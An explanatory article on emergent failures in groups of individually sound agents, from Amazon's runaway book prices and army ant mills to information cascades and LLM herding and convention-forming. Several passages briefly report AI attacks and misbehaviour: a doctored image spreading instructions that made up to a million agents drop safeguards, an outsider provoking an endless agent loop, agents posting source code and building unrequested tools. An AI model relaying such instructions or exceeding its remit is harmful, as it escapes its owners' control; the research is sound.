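# How collectives of individually sound AI agents fail

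## What it means for sound agents to fail as a group

Emergent failure is a harmful outcome that a group of agents produces through its interactions, even though each member does its own job properly. It occurs in ant colonies, computer networks and markets, and AI safety researchers now study it because organisations have begun to deploy AI agents in groups. A small but unusually well-documented case occurred on Amazon in April 2011, when two booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. On 18 April the more expensive copy was priced at $23,698,655.93, while used copies started at $35.54.

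Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley whose lab had wanted to buy the book, worked out the cause by reloading the page day after day. As Eisen (2011) explained in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, profnath's program set its price once a day to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The two steps make a round, and each round multiplies both prices by

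0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After n rounds, a starting price has therefore grown by a factor of 1.2684 to the power n. If bordeebook's copy had started at $100, it would cost about $127 after one round, about $1,078 after ten and about $23.4 million after 52, which would take less than eight weeks at one round a day. The real prices fit the formula closely. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that the more expensive copy was priced at $2,198,177.95 on the day the lab first looked, and ten rounds of growth from there end within $50 of the peak.

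Each rule produces a stable price when the competitor's price is fixed. Against a competitor who always charges $100, profnath's rule stays at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. When each program's output becomes the other's input, only the product of the two factors determines whether prices rise or fall. A product of exactly 1 would have kept prices steady. If profnath had undercut by more than about 21 percent, the product would have been below 1, and the same two programs would have driven the book's price towards zero.

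Both sellers probably had sensible motives. Profnath wanted the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book, relied on its better customer rating to attract an order, and needed the markup to cover buying a copy elsewhere. Neither seller answered questions from the press, so this is unconfirmed. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Somebody seems to have corrected the price without changing the pricing rules, because the price then climbed again. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found it at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reported it at $976.98 the following Monday.

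### The basic terms

An *agent*, in the broad sense, is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as an ant or a pricing program. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "AI agent" for systems that decide adaptively instead of following a set plan, which would exclude both booksellers' programs. The broad sense is more useful for studying group failure, because the arithmetic above does not depend on how clever the agents are. A *language-model agent* (or LLM agent) is a large language model together with the software that lets it act, such as tools, a memory and a way to exchange messages.

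A *local rule* is a policy by which an agent acts on what it can observe nearby, without a view of the whole group. Bordeebook's program acted on one number on a web page. An ant may act on the scent just ahead, which is how ants can end up following one another in a circle until they die. A *collective* is a set of agents whose actions change what other members observe. The members don't need to exchange messages. The two pricing programs affected each other only through the prices on Amazon's page.

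*Feedback* occurs when part of a system's output returns as its input. It can dampen a system's behaviour as well as amplify it (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). In *positive feedback*, the amplifying kind, an effect strengthens its own cause, so small differences grow. In the textbook case, the factor of 1.2684 measures the strength of this feedback.

An *individually sound agent* does what its designer intended and follows a rule that gives good results when judged alone or in normal conditions. An *emergent failure* is a harmful group outcome that arises from the interaction of individually sound agents, without requiring any broken, hostile or misaligned member. A misaligned agent pursues something other than what the person it acts for wants. Emergent failures can be predictable. Anyone who had seen both pricing factors could have predicted the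 spiral with simple arithmetic, but not from either factor alone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts among multi-agent risks those that are entirely absent when agents operate individually. The harm may not lie in any single action either. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a withdrawal from a shared reserve can serve one agent's current demand, while similar withdrawals by several agents deplete the reserve for all of them.

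### A test for "no single agent is misaligned"

After an accident it is easy to say that nobody was at fault, and hard to check. Three conditions make the claim testable:

1. Each agent meets its specification.
2. The specification is reasonable for an agent acting alone.
3. Replacing any one agent with a correct copy, meaning a fresh one that meets the same specification, leaves the failure in place.

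The booksellers' case is an example of sound agents failing as a group, though not a perfect one. As far as anyone can tell from outside, both programs met their specifications to several decimal places, and reinstalling either would have changed nothing. Whether the specifications were reasonable is more debatable. Victor Rosenman, who ran a company that sells pricing software, told CNN that the lack of a price ceiling was "a very basic mistake". That is fair, but with a ceiling the prices would still have climbed until they reached it and then stayed there, which is a milder failure of the same kind. And a seller whose competitor keeps a steady, ordinary price never needs a ceiling.

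The replacement condition requires replacing an agent with a copy, not with an agent that follows a better rule. If profnath's factor had been 0.78, prices would have spiralled downwards. But the factor of 0.9983 was not a defect, because selling one book gives a seller no reason to offer a 22 percent discount.

These conditions distinguish emergent failure from broken components, misaligned members and attacks. A program that misreads a decimal point is a broken component because it does not meet its specification, and replacing it with a working copy fixes the problem. The same goes for a misaligned member, such as a purchasing agent that steers orders to a supplier its owner never chose. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes agents whose uncoordinated requests to a tool add up to a denial of service, which can be an emergent failure. It also describes a compromised agent that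 relays an intruder's instructions to the others, which cannot be one because the harm depends on the intruder.

All three conditions are necessary, because replacement alone can mislead. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and co-workers in which a single doctored image set off instructions that spread through a network of up to a million agents and made them drop their safeguards. If one infected agent is replaced with a clean copy, its neighbours may infect it again. The failure survives the replacement, but it is still an attack, recognisable as one because the infected agents no longer meet their specifications. A flaw that all members share can mislead in a similar way. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models are all vulnerable to the same input. If that vulnerability violates the specification, every agent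 has the same individual defect.

An agent that gets one task in a hundred wrong may be acceptable on its own, but such errors can still compound in a network. The specification therefore has to state an acceptable error rate in advance; otherwise nobody can say whether the agent met the specification.

Agents with incompatible instructions are a borderline case. Each agent may meet every condition of the test, but comparing the instructions reveals the defect before any agent has acted, and whoever combined them is responsible for it. The test also leaves open whether a truly aligned agent would have foreseen the group's result and held back.

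### How a language model can follow a local rule

"Local" describes the information an agent has, not how simple its rule is. A language model's policy, the mapping from what it has read to what it does next, is a local rule just as a bookseller's one-line pricing rule is, even though the policy is spread over a vast number of parameters and nobody can write it out.

At every step, a language-model agent acts on its context, which consists of its instructions, recent messages, tool results and whatever its memory supplies. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes groups in which each agent has its own prompt, context and objectives. An agent's context doesn't include what other agents are doing at that moment unless some channel carries that information there. An agent's information about its own work can also be out of date. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* lists stale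 goals and truncated context among the hazards of long tasks. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes "local interaction rules" at the level of single exchanges and cascades at the level of whole populations.

Copies of a model also respond alike. Duplicating software costs almost nothing, and Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power a great many agents. Two copies with the same context won't always produce the same words, since developers usually let a model pick among likely continuations partly at random, but their choices are usually similar. When many copies receive the same signal, they therefore tend to act the same way at once. This is already a danger with trading algorithms, which can all sell at the same time when their strategies are similar and their signals are highly correlated.

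The comparison with ants is limited because a language-model agent can reason about the other agents. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find this easier, which could help them coordinate. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that interacting agents on several benchmarks could reason about self-interest but failed to coordinate in a way that turned the reasoning into an advantage. That finding rests on studies from 2024 and 2025, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

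### Where emergent failure sits among multi-agent risks

The standard overview of the wider field is the report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems. It sorts failures into three *failure modes*, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

*Miscoordination* means that agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. GPT-3.5 is old, so the exact rates matter little now, but the mechanism does not depend on the model. Either convention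 is safe when all drivers follow it, but mixing the two can block the emergency vehicle. Miscoordination is a central kind of emergent failure, though the driving example is close to the border case of incompatible instructions.

*Conflict* covers agents with partly different objectives who reach a result they could have improved for at least one of them without making the others worse off. It includes war and extortion, which have little to do with sound agents going wrong by accident. It also includes users exhausting a shared resource when each takes a reasonable amount, which is a form of emergent failure.

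*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors, apparently because the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. This can happen without any developer intending it. Colluding agents succeed at working together, and the harm falls on outsiders, so collusion is at most related to the failures in which a group defeats its own purposes.

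Hammond and colleagues mention the fly textbook in a footnote to their discussion of collusion in markets, and again as an amusing example of a feedback loop. It fits better as a feedback loop, because colluding sellers profit from a high price, while profnath and bordeebook had raised their prices too high for anyone to buy the book.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven overlapping *risk factors*, mechanisms that can lead to any of the failure modes. They do not regard the list as complete. Some factors are much more relevant to emergent failure than others.

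| Risk factor | Meaning | Bearing on emergent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | Central where agents cannot share information in time; deliberate deception falls outside |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole network's behaviour | Central, including the correlated failures of similar models |
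| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour certain traits | Background: they help explain where the agents' rules come from |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another produce loops, cycles or chaos | Central; the textbook spiral belongs here |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or cannot escape rigid ones | Occasional |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Possible, but not required |
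| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit agents and the links between them | Outside, because it needs an attacker |

A group can fail badly without pursuing a goal, so emergent failure is distinct from emergent agency, the factor most easily confused with it. One could describe the two pricing programs as a single agent that wanted an expensive book, but this predicts nothing beyond what the multiplication already predicts. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* has since proposed a formal way to look for it.

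Sound agents can fail as a group even when one organisation controls them all. Reid and colleagues, who write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", restricted their analysis to this case and identified six ways for the group to fail. For example, agents can reinforce one another's errors or misjudge what other agents know.

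## Ant mills and trails that trap their followers

An ant mill is a group of army ants running in a closed circle, each ant following those ahead and leading those behind. Biologists call this sustained rotation *circular milling*. It is probably the best-known emergent failure in nature, and every ant in the circle behaves as a healthy army ant normally does.

That working day depends on the ants following one another. A colony of *Eciton burchellii*, a species from Central and South America, can have half a million workers, and up to 200,000 of them hunt in a single raid. They are almost blind, and no ant leads. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 16* describes how the ants at the front press a few centimetres onto new ground, leave a little scent and turn back into the crowd while others take their place. Each ant responds to the scent under its antennae and the bodies it touches.

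A mill forms in these steps:

1. A group loses contact with the main column. According to Couzin and Franks (2002), in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants*, mills form when a moderate number of ants end up in a confined area away from the colony, either in a laboratory or, in the wild, during exceptionally severe rain.
2. The ants keep following whatever scent and neighbours they can find. Sooner or later the front of the group runs into the group's own trail.
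3. The front ants follow that trail like any other. Ant trails carry no chemical sign of direction, as Ribeiro, Helene and colleagues (2009), in *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails*, point out, so the scent cannot tell an ant that it is going round in a circle.
4. Each lap adds fresh scent. Ants running against the majority keep colliding with it and turn around, until the whole group runs the same way.
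5. Every ant now has fresh scent beneath it and a nestmate just ahead, exactly as it would in a healthy column.

Couzin and Franks simulated how the collisions produce a common direction. They filmed *Eciton burchellii* in Panama and based the speeds of their simulated ants on the tracks of 226 real ones. Each simulated ant turned towards the antenna where the scent was stronger. If another ant was within touching range, it slowed down and turned away instead. The simulated trail was a short straight strip, and an ant that left at one end came back in at the other, as if on a circle.

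The simulated ants started out facing both ways at random, and by chance slightly more of them went one way. Those in the minority had more head-on collisions and so turned around more often, which enlarged the majority and made it even harder to go the other way. This positive feedback produced a shared direction only at moderate settings of the model. Ants that turned too slowly caused congestion, and ants that turned too sharply never lined up. The model kept the amount of scent on the trail fixed, so it leaves out the separate feedback loop in which every lap strengthens the trail. Collisions alone are therefore enough to give a mill its direction.

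### Beebe's mill, and whether mills always end in death

In 1921 the American naturalist William Beebe published an account of a mill he saw in British Guiana. People at his research station had killed about three-quarters of an army ant colony nesting by an outhouse, and that night the survivors wandered without a common direction. At six the next morning Beebe found them marching in a column, six lines wide in many places. The column formed a loop 1,200 feet (about 370 metres) long, running down to the river and back to join itself near the old nest. Most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, as workers do when a colony moves to a new nest.

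Beebe estimated that one lap took about two and a half hours. The walking speeds he timed, 2 to 2.75 inches a second, give only one and a half to two hours, so he may have allowed for stops. Heavy rain at noon almost broke up the column for an hour, but the lines rejoined when the sun came back. The ants were still circling at midnight. By the second morning many had dropped their loads and the column had slowed. Beebe guessed that they had circled perhaps fifteen times, which at his lap time would take a day and a half.

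By then only a thin single line was left. One exhausted ant strayed from the circle along the beach and confused the ants behind it. Several others followed its scent, and the rest gradually left the loop for the jungle. Beebe never learned whether they survived.

Popular accounts usually say that a mill ends only when its ants die. Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) retells Beebe's own case, yet states that nothing can break the cycle and that the ants march until they die. Hern (2013), in *Circular mills*, quotes a similar claim from *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History*, a 2003 article by the evolutionary biologist Frédéric Delsuc, in which the ants run in a dense circle "until they all die from exhaustion". Mills can kill, and most of the ants in Beebe's circle died, but the circle eventually broke after a single straggler started the escape. It probably broke late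 because a thin line of tired ants lays less scent, which gives a stray trail a better chance of competing with it.

The classic scientific study is Schneirla (1944), *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, which analyses a mill of *Eciton praedator* in the open on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Delsuc cites it for the explanation that mills form when something disturbs the ants' scent communication and separates a group of foragers from the raiding column. Schneirla compared the case with a laboratory mill of another army ant, with caterpillars that follow one another in circles, and with schools of fish, which mill without leaving a trail.

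### Why selection keeps the rule

A rule that sometimes kills its followers can survive if it benefits the colony enough the rest of the time. A colony of *Eciton burchellii* can bring home more than 30,000 prey items from one raid. The collision rule that gives a mill its direction also organises this traffic. Outbound ants mostly use the two edges of the trail and returning ants the middle, which reduces collisions. Couzin and Franks varied how sharply simulated ants turned away from others and found that the real ants' behaviour lies in the range where lanes form and traffic flows best.

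Ants on a raid also have an individual sense of direction, which ants in a mill seem to lack. If an experimenter turns a raiding ant around on a natural trail, it soon resumes its old direction without help from its neighbours. This sense lets two streams of ants pass each other in a raid. Nobody had observed stable two-way traffic in a mill when Couzin and Franks wrote. Following may therefore be a safe rule mainly because, in normal conditions, ants combine it with a second source of information.

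Army ants' gains from hunting in such numbers are less certain. *Directional raids by army ants as an adaption to patchily distributed food* (2018) lists several possible benefits, such as building bridges out of their own bodies and overwhelming large prey, but gives reasons to think these benefits are not always large. Living bridges occupy many ants that could be foraging and improve traffic only a little, and most army ants eat the colonies of other social insects, which cannot run away.

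Delsuc explained the ant mill by the evolutionary history of army ants. These ants always forage in groups, move their nests often, and have wingless queens, a set of traits known as the army ant syndrome. In the family tree that Delsuc relied on, the set had evolved only once, and the descendants of those first army ants had kept it ever since. On this account, the mill was a drawback of a successful way of life that the ants could not easily abandon.

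In a later genetic study, *Convergent Evolution of the Army Ant Syndrome and Congruence in Big-Data Phylogenetics*, Borowiec (2019) compared 2,166 stretches of DNA across 155 species from the ants' subfamily. Most of the analyses strongly supported separate origins of the syndrome in the Old World and the New World, although some relationships depended on the method. Two origins make the syndrome look more like a useful adaptation and less like a historical accident. The other half of Delsuc's argument still holds, since no known army ant species has lost any of the syndrome's traits. A colony whose workers began to hunt alone would need to change much else about how it lives.

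### Milling as one state of a group

Fish can mill without scent because aligning with neighbours is enough. *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2002) simulates animals that respond to neighbours at three distances. Each animal turns away from any neighbour that is very close. If there is none, it aligns with neighbours in a middle zone and moves towards those in an outer zone.

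Changing the width of the middle zone, the alignment zone, changes how the whole group moves. With almost no alignment zone, the animals form a loose swarm with little common direction. With a somewhat wider one and a wide outer zone, they circle an empty centre in a formation called a torus. With an even wider alignment zone, they travel together in one direction. The animals are equally healthy in all three states, so checking them individually would not reveal the cause of the milling. Telling a torus from a swarm requires measuring the group's rotation.

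At the same zone width, a simulated group could also hold different formations depending on how it had been moving before, so restoring an earlier width does not always restore the earlier behaviour.

Milling can also be useful. *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach* (2018) suggests that the marine worm *Symsagittifera roscoffensis* uses mills to gather into dense films that catch sunlight. Newcomers join on the outside, the worms already circling move inwards to avoid them, and the centre eventually stops. This would explain why small mills were hollow and larger ones were filled in. The worms get light where they stop, whereas Beebe's ants were carrying their brood to a nest outside the loop.

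### Lock-in on a forked bridge

A trail can trap its followers without being a circle. *Lock-in* is a state that a group keeps reinforcing after a better one has become available. The clearest demonstrations are the double-bridge experiments that Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and colleagues published in 1989 and 1990. They connected a nest of Argentine ants to another area by a bridge that split into two branches and rejoined. When the branches were equally long, the ants used both at first, but most of the traffic soon concentrated on one, determined by chance.

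The researchers described an ant's decision at the fork with a choice function:

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

P(A) is the probability that the next ant takes branch A. A and B are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch, which stand in for the amount of scent on it. The constant k measures how attractive an unmarked branch is. The larger k is, the more traffic it takes to sway the choice. The exponent n measures how strongly ants respond to a difference in scent. Values of about k = 20 and n = 2 fitted the Argentine ants' choices.

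If 30 ants have taken A and 10 have taken B, then P(A) = 50² / (50² + 30²) = 2,500 / 3,400, or about 0.74. The same calculation for other counts shows how a preference develops:

| Ants so far on A | Ants so far on B | A's share of past traffic | Chance that the next ant takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none yet | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.52 |
| 30 | 10 | 75% | 0.74 |
| 300 | 100 | 75% | 0.88 |

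A single ant hardly matters. At 30 to 10, the next ant is slightly less likely to choose A than A's past share would suggest, so the lead isn't growing yet. At 300 to 100 the share is the same, but the chance is well above it and the lead grows. The turning point follows from the formula. For n = 2, the condition that P(A) exceeds A's past share simplifies to

(A − B)(AB − k²) > 0

The busier branch therefore pulls further ahead once the product of the two counts exceeds k², which is 400 here. An even split becomes unstable after about 20 ants have taken each branch. With n = 1 this never happens, because the chance of choosing the busier branch stays below its share of past choices. The group's strong preference depends on each ant responding more than proportionally to the scent.

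When one branch is shorter and both are open from the start, the same process usually leads the ants to the shorter one. Ants on the short branch complete their trips sooner, so scent builds up there first, and the ants don't need to compare the two lengths.

But when the researchers offered only the long branch for 30 minutes and then added the short one, only a few ants used the short branch, and the colony stayed with the long one. If 200 ants had already taken the long branch, then by the choice function the next ant would take the short one with a probability of 20² / (20² + 220²), or about 0.8 percent. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the same trap for established ant trails in general, where a few workers may find a shortcut by chance, but their faint trail can't compete with the well-trodden one.

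Evaporation mostly removes trails that ants have stopped using, so it may not free a colony from a locked-in trail, which stays busy. If ants add q marks a minute and a fraction r of the scent evaporates each minute, the trail settles at a strength of q / r. With ten marks a minute and 5 percent evaporation, that is 200 marks, and a new branch attracts the next ant 0.8 percent of the time, as before. With 50 percent evaporation, the trail settles at 20 marks, and the new branch attracts one ant in five. These rates are only illustrative. Fast evaporation makes it easier to switch, but a good route also fades soon after traffic pauses.

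Errors are the other way for ants to escape a trail, because an ant has to walk on the unmarked branch before that branch can gain any scent. In simulations, Couzin and Franks found that errors in sensing scent made ants lose the trail sooner. They suggest that this can benefit some species, because lost ants discover new food. Army ants make very few such errors, probably because an ant that loses the scent also loses the swarm. This precision helps them on raids, but it also means that few ants stray from a mill and break it up.

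A second source of information can also help. Ribeiro and colleagues gave leaf-cutting ants separate one-way bridges to and from their food, so that every familiar cue led them back to a bridge they couldn't use. Ants in 22 of 25 nests still learned to forage this way, typically within a few days. They relied on the direction of the light and failed in the dark. Army ants are almost blind, so they have less other information to use when a trail misleads them.

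Crowding can also loosen lock-in. In *Optimal traffic organisation in ants under crowded conditions*, Dussutour, Fourcassie and colleagues gave ants a choice of two routes. At low densities, scent concentrated the traffic on one of them. At high densities, ants pushed one another onto the second route before the flow declined. This pushing acted as negative feedback, because it diverted more ants as the main route became busier. A long trail that isn't crowded doesn't get this correction.

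### A conversational loop between two agents

The closest counterpart among language-model agents is a long exchange between two agents, Ash and Flux, that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately provoked in *Agents of Chaos*. Both agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and had their own machines, memory files and accounts on the chat service Discord. A researcher who owned neither agent told each to answer every message the other posted with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The researcher then started them off with a question about how agents coordinate.

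Two versions of the paper differ on what followed. In the preprint of 23 February 2026, the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), roughly the length of a short novel. In the web version, which appears to be later and links to the message logs, it lasted about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents themselves stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The web version gives no token count. The shorter duration is probably correct, and it is unclear whether the token figure still applies.

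Like an ant in a mill, each agent kept finding what its rule required, which was a new message to answer. This rule is also harmless in ordinary use, because a person who gets a reply and a follow-up question eventually leaves the conversation, but when two agents follow it, each reply prompts another.

The loop resembles a mill only in part, though. A mill needs no instigator, while this loop began with an instruction from somebody who had no authority over either agent. Shapira and colleagues classify it as an attack, since an outsider could use it to run up an owner's costs, so it isn't a clean case of emergent failure. The loop also didn't grow, because each message produced one reply, whereas a mill's trail gets stronger with every lap and holds its followers more firmly. The agents also did more than repeat themselves. They designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a reusable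 skill, although nobody had asked for one.

An earlier attempt in the same study resembles a mill more closely in one respect, because Flux, like the ants, followed a trail it had laid itself. The researcher had asked Ash to compare notes with Flux about their recent projects. Flux began to mistake its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux, and it posted its source code to compare itself with this supposed twin. Unlike the ants in Beebe's circle, Flux could reason about what was happening, and after about six minutes it worked out the mistake and ended the exchange. Ash had correctly described the confusion while it was happening but did nothing to stop it.

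## Copying others until the group settles on an error

Patients waiting for a kidney transplant sometimes refuse a good organ because the patients ahead of them refused it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a life-and-death example of people learning from one another. Each refusal is reasonable, since the earlier patients may have known something about the organ. But a long run of refusals can start with two people who had ordinary doubts. Unlike army ants, which have little besides the trail to go by, these patients set aside evidence of their own.

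Economists call it an *information cascade* when agents decide in sequence and each copies earlier choices, ignoring its own evidence. Only the choices spread, whereas in a power grid's failure cascade, one part's shutdown overloads the next.

### How two choices can decide for everyone

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model. People decide one after another whether to adopt something that has an even chance of being worth adopting. Each person receives a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Nobody wants to conform for its own sake.

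Suppose that signals are right two times in three.

1. The first person follows their own signal.
2. The second person can infer the first signal from the first choice. If their own signal agrees, they follow it. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and they toss a coin.
3. Suppose the first two people both adopt. This happens with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 if adopting is right, and 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 if it is wrong, so the odds are 5 to 2 in favour. An unfavourable signal of the third person's own would halve the odds to 5 to 4. Adopting is still the better bet, so the third person adopts whatever their signal.
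4. The third choice therefore tells the fourth person nothing. They face the same odds of 5 to 2 and also adopt, as does everyone after them.

Two rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

After two people, the group is in the right cascade with probability 5/9, in the wrong one with probability 2/9, and in neither with probability 2/9. In the last case the process begins again, so the long-run probability of a wrong cascade is

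(2/9) / (1 − 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29 percent

Cascades also start quickly. After ten people, only about one group in 1,800 is still without one.

A person who decided alone would be wrong 33 percent of the time, so watching the others hardly helps. If 101 people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Better signals reduce the problem, but even when signals are right nine times in ten, the group ends in the wrong cascade about 6 percent of the time.

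Ignoring one's own signal is rational in this model because each person is judged only on their own choice. People later in the sequence lose the benefit of seeing an independent decision, and the first two people end up with nearly all the influence. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian et al., 2026) describes a similar pattern in networks, where connected groups reliably reach consensus, but the consensus tends to be correct only when influence is spread widely enough.

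Unlike an ant trail, this cascade doesn't get stronger as more people join. The odds in favour of adopting are 5 to 2 whether two people have adopted or two thousand. A single contrary signal that everyone can see, as reliable as the private ones, lowers them to 5 to 4. The next person with an unfavourable signal then faces odds of 5 to 8 and rejects. However, the cascade is only this fragile if people understand that the later choices carry no information. Someone who counts two thousand adoptions as two thousand pieces of evidence is much harder to persuade.

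### Language models that see what is popular

Showing agents a running total of others' choices encourages that mistake. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a well-known 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. The new version used 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs, which the agents knew only by title and lyrics. Each agent picked four songs to read and decided which of them to recommend.

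For each model, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. Their recommendations measured each song's own appeal. In 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In half of these worlds, the songs were also sorted by popularity.

Random halves of a population produced almost the same ranking without the counts, but when the counts were shown, the same model and songs produced different hits in different worlds. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's own appeal did.

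In the human data, popularity moved closer to the songs' own appeal between the first and second half of the experiment in 15 of 16 worlds. The language models did not reliably correct themselves in this way, and with sorted lists their average change was close to zero. The comparison is rough because the people listened to real recordings and could sample as many songs as they liked. More capable models strayed less from their independent choices. With sorted lists, GPT-5 strayed about as far as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B strayed more than eight times as far. Song preferences have no correct answer, so the experiment shows a group drifting from its own taste rather than from the truth.

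### A word game that gives a group its own preference

A group can also settle on a shared choice when no agent sees a majority or a running total. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the *naming game*, which researchers use to study how conventions form. A typical group had 24 agents, all running on the same model.

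In each turn, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; if not, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt shows its own choices, its partners' choices and the points from its last five turns. Agents are told to maximise their own score and are never told about a larger group, so they are rewarded only for matching their current partner.

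Groups still reached agreement. With three of the four models, all 24 agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Agents also reached agreement in groups of 200 and with all 26 letters on the list.

If the letters were interchangeable, each should win about equally often. With the whole alphabet available, the groups always chose A, as expected, since individual agents strongly preferred it. With ten-letter lists without A, single agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no significant preference, yet their groups favoured some letters over others. This is *collective bias*, a group preference that differs from the members' preferences before they interact.

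A simpler game with only the letters Q and M shows where the bias comes from. An agent running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in its first turn and 48.7 percent in its second, neither significantly different from an even split, but 56.3 percent in its third. The agents almost always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch, but they treated the two letters differently after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. This difference appears only after two failed attempts to coordinate, so a test of agents with empty memories can't detect it.

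Agents that encountered the favoured letter more often went on to match on it more often, and this positive feedback leads the group to agreement.

The researchers tested how firmly a convention holds by adding agents that always used the rival letter. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 percent, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Similar experiments with humans have found a threshold of about 25 percent. Some groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents. A committed minority can threaten a group or be used to steer it deliberately.

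Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that every model they asked described the game as having a single opponent. Sticking to the first successful letter is a good strategy against one opponent, but it would hinder agreement in a group, where different pairs first succeed with different letters. Knowledge of the game also doesn't determine whether Q or M should win. The reply is convincing about collective bias but less conclusive about how much the models' general knowledge of coordination helps them agree at all.

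### Why the size of the group matters

A group's preference for M over Q does no harm, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues repeated the two-option game with words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). They tested eleven word pairs on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B, running 1,000 games with 24 agents for each combination of word pair and model.

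Having a model answer every turn of so many games would be too expensive. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers five turns can have only 1,365 histories. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing either word after every possible history, then simulated the games by drawing from these probabilities. They checked this method on Phi-4 with a shorter memory by comparing the probabilities with the model's written answers for 64 histories. The two differed significantly for four histories, about as many as would be expected by chance.

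Interaction changed the agents' initial bias in three ways:

- **Amplified.** With "American" and "Mexican", single agents already leaned towards "Mexican", and groups chose it more often than that leaning would suggest.
- **Created.** With "White" and "African", single agents were neutral, but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversed.** With "straight" and "gay", single agents leaned towards "straight", but groups favoured "gay".

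These examples hold for both GPT-4o and Llama, but other results varied by model. With "her" and "his", all four models started with nearly the same leaning. Groups running on Qwen and Phi-4 then favoured "her", while those running on GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his", a difference that could not have been predicted from the agents' first choices.

The bias also depended on the number of agents. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the share of games that ended with "African" rose across four group sizes, from 0.626 in the smallest to 0.720, 0.981 and then 1.00 in the largest.

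To explain this, Flint and colleagues described an infinitely large group with a *mean-field equation*, which replaces individual encounters with their average effect:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the fraction of agents with history k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. The product x_i x_j is the chance of such a meeting, so the double sum counts the agents arriving at history k, and the term −x_k counts those leaving it.

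A *fixed point* is a state in which arrivals and departures balance for every history, so the group stops changing. Full agreement on either word is usually a fixed point, because everyone remembers only that word and keeps using it. A fixed point is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that lead the group to it.

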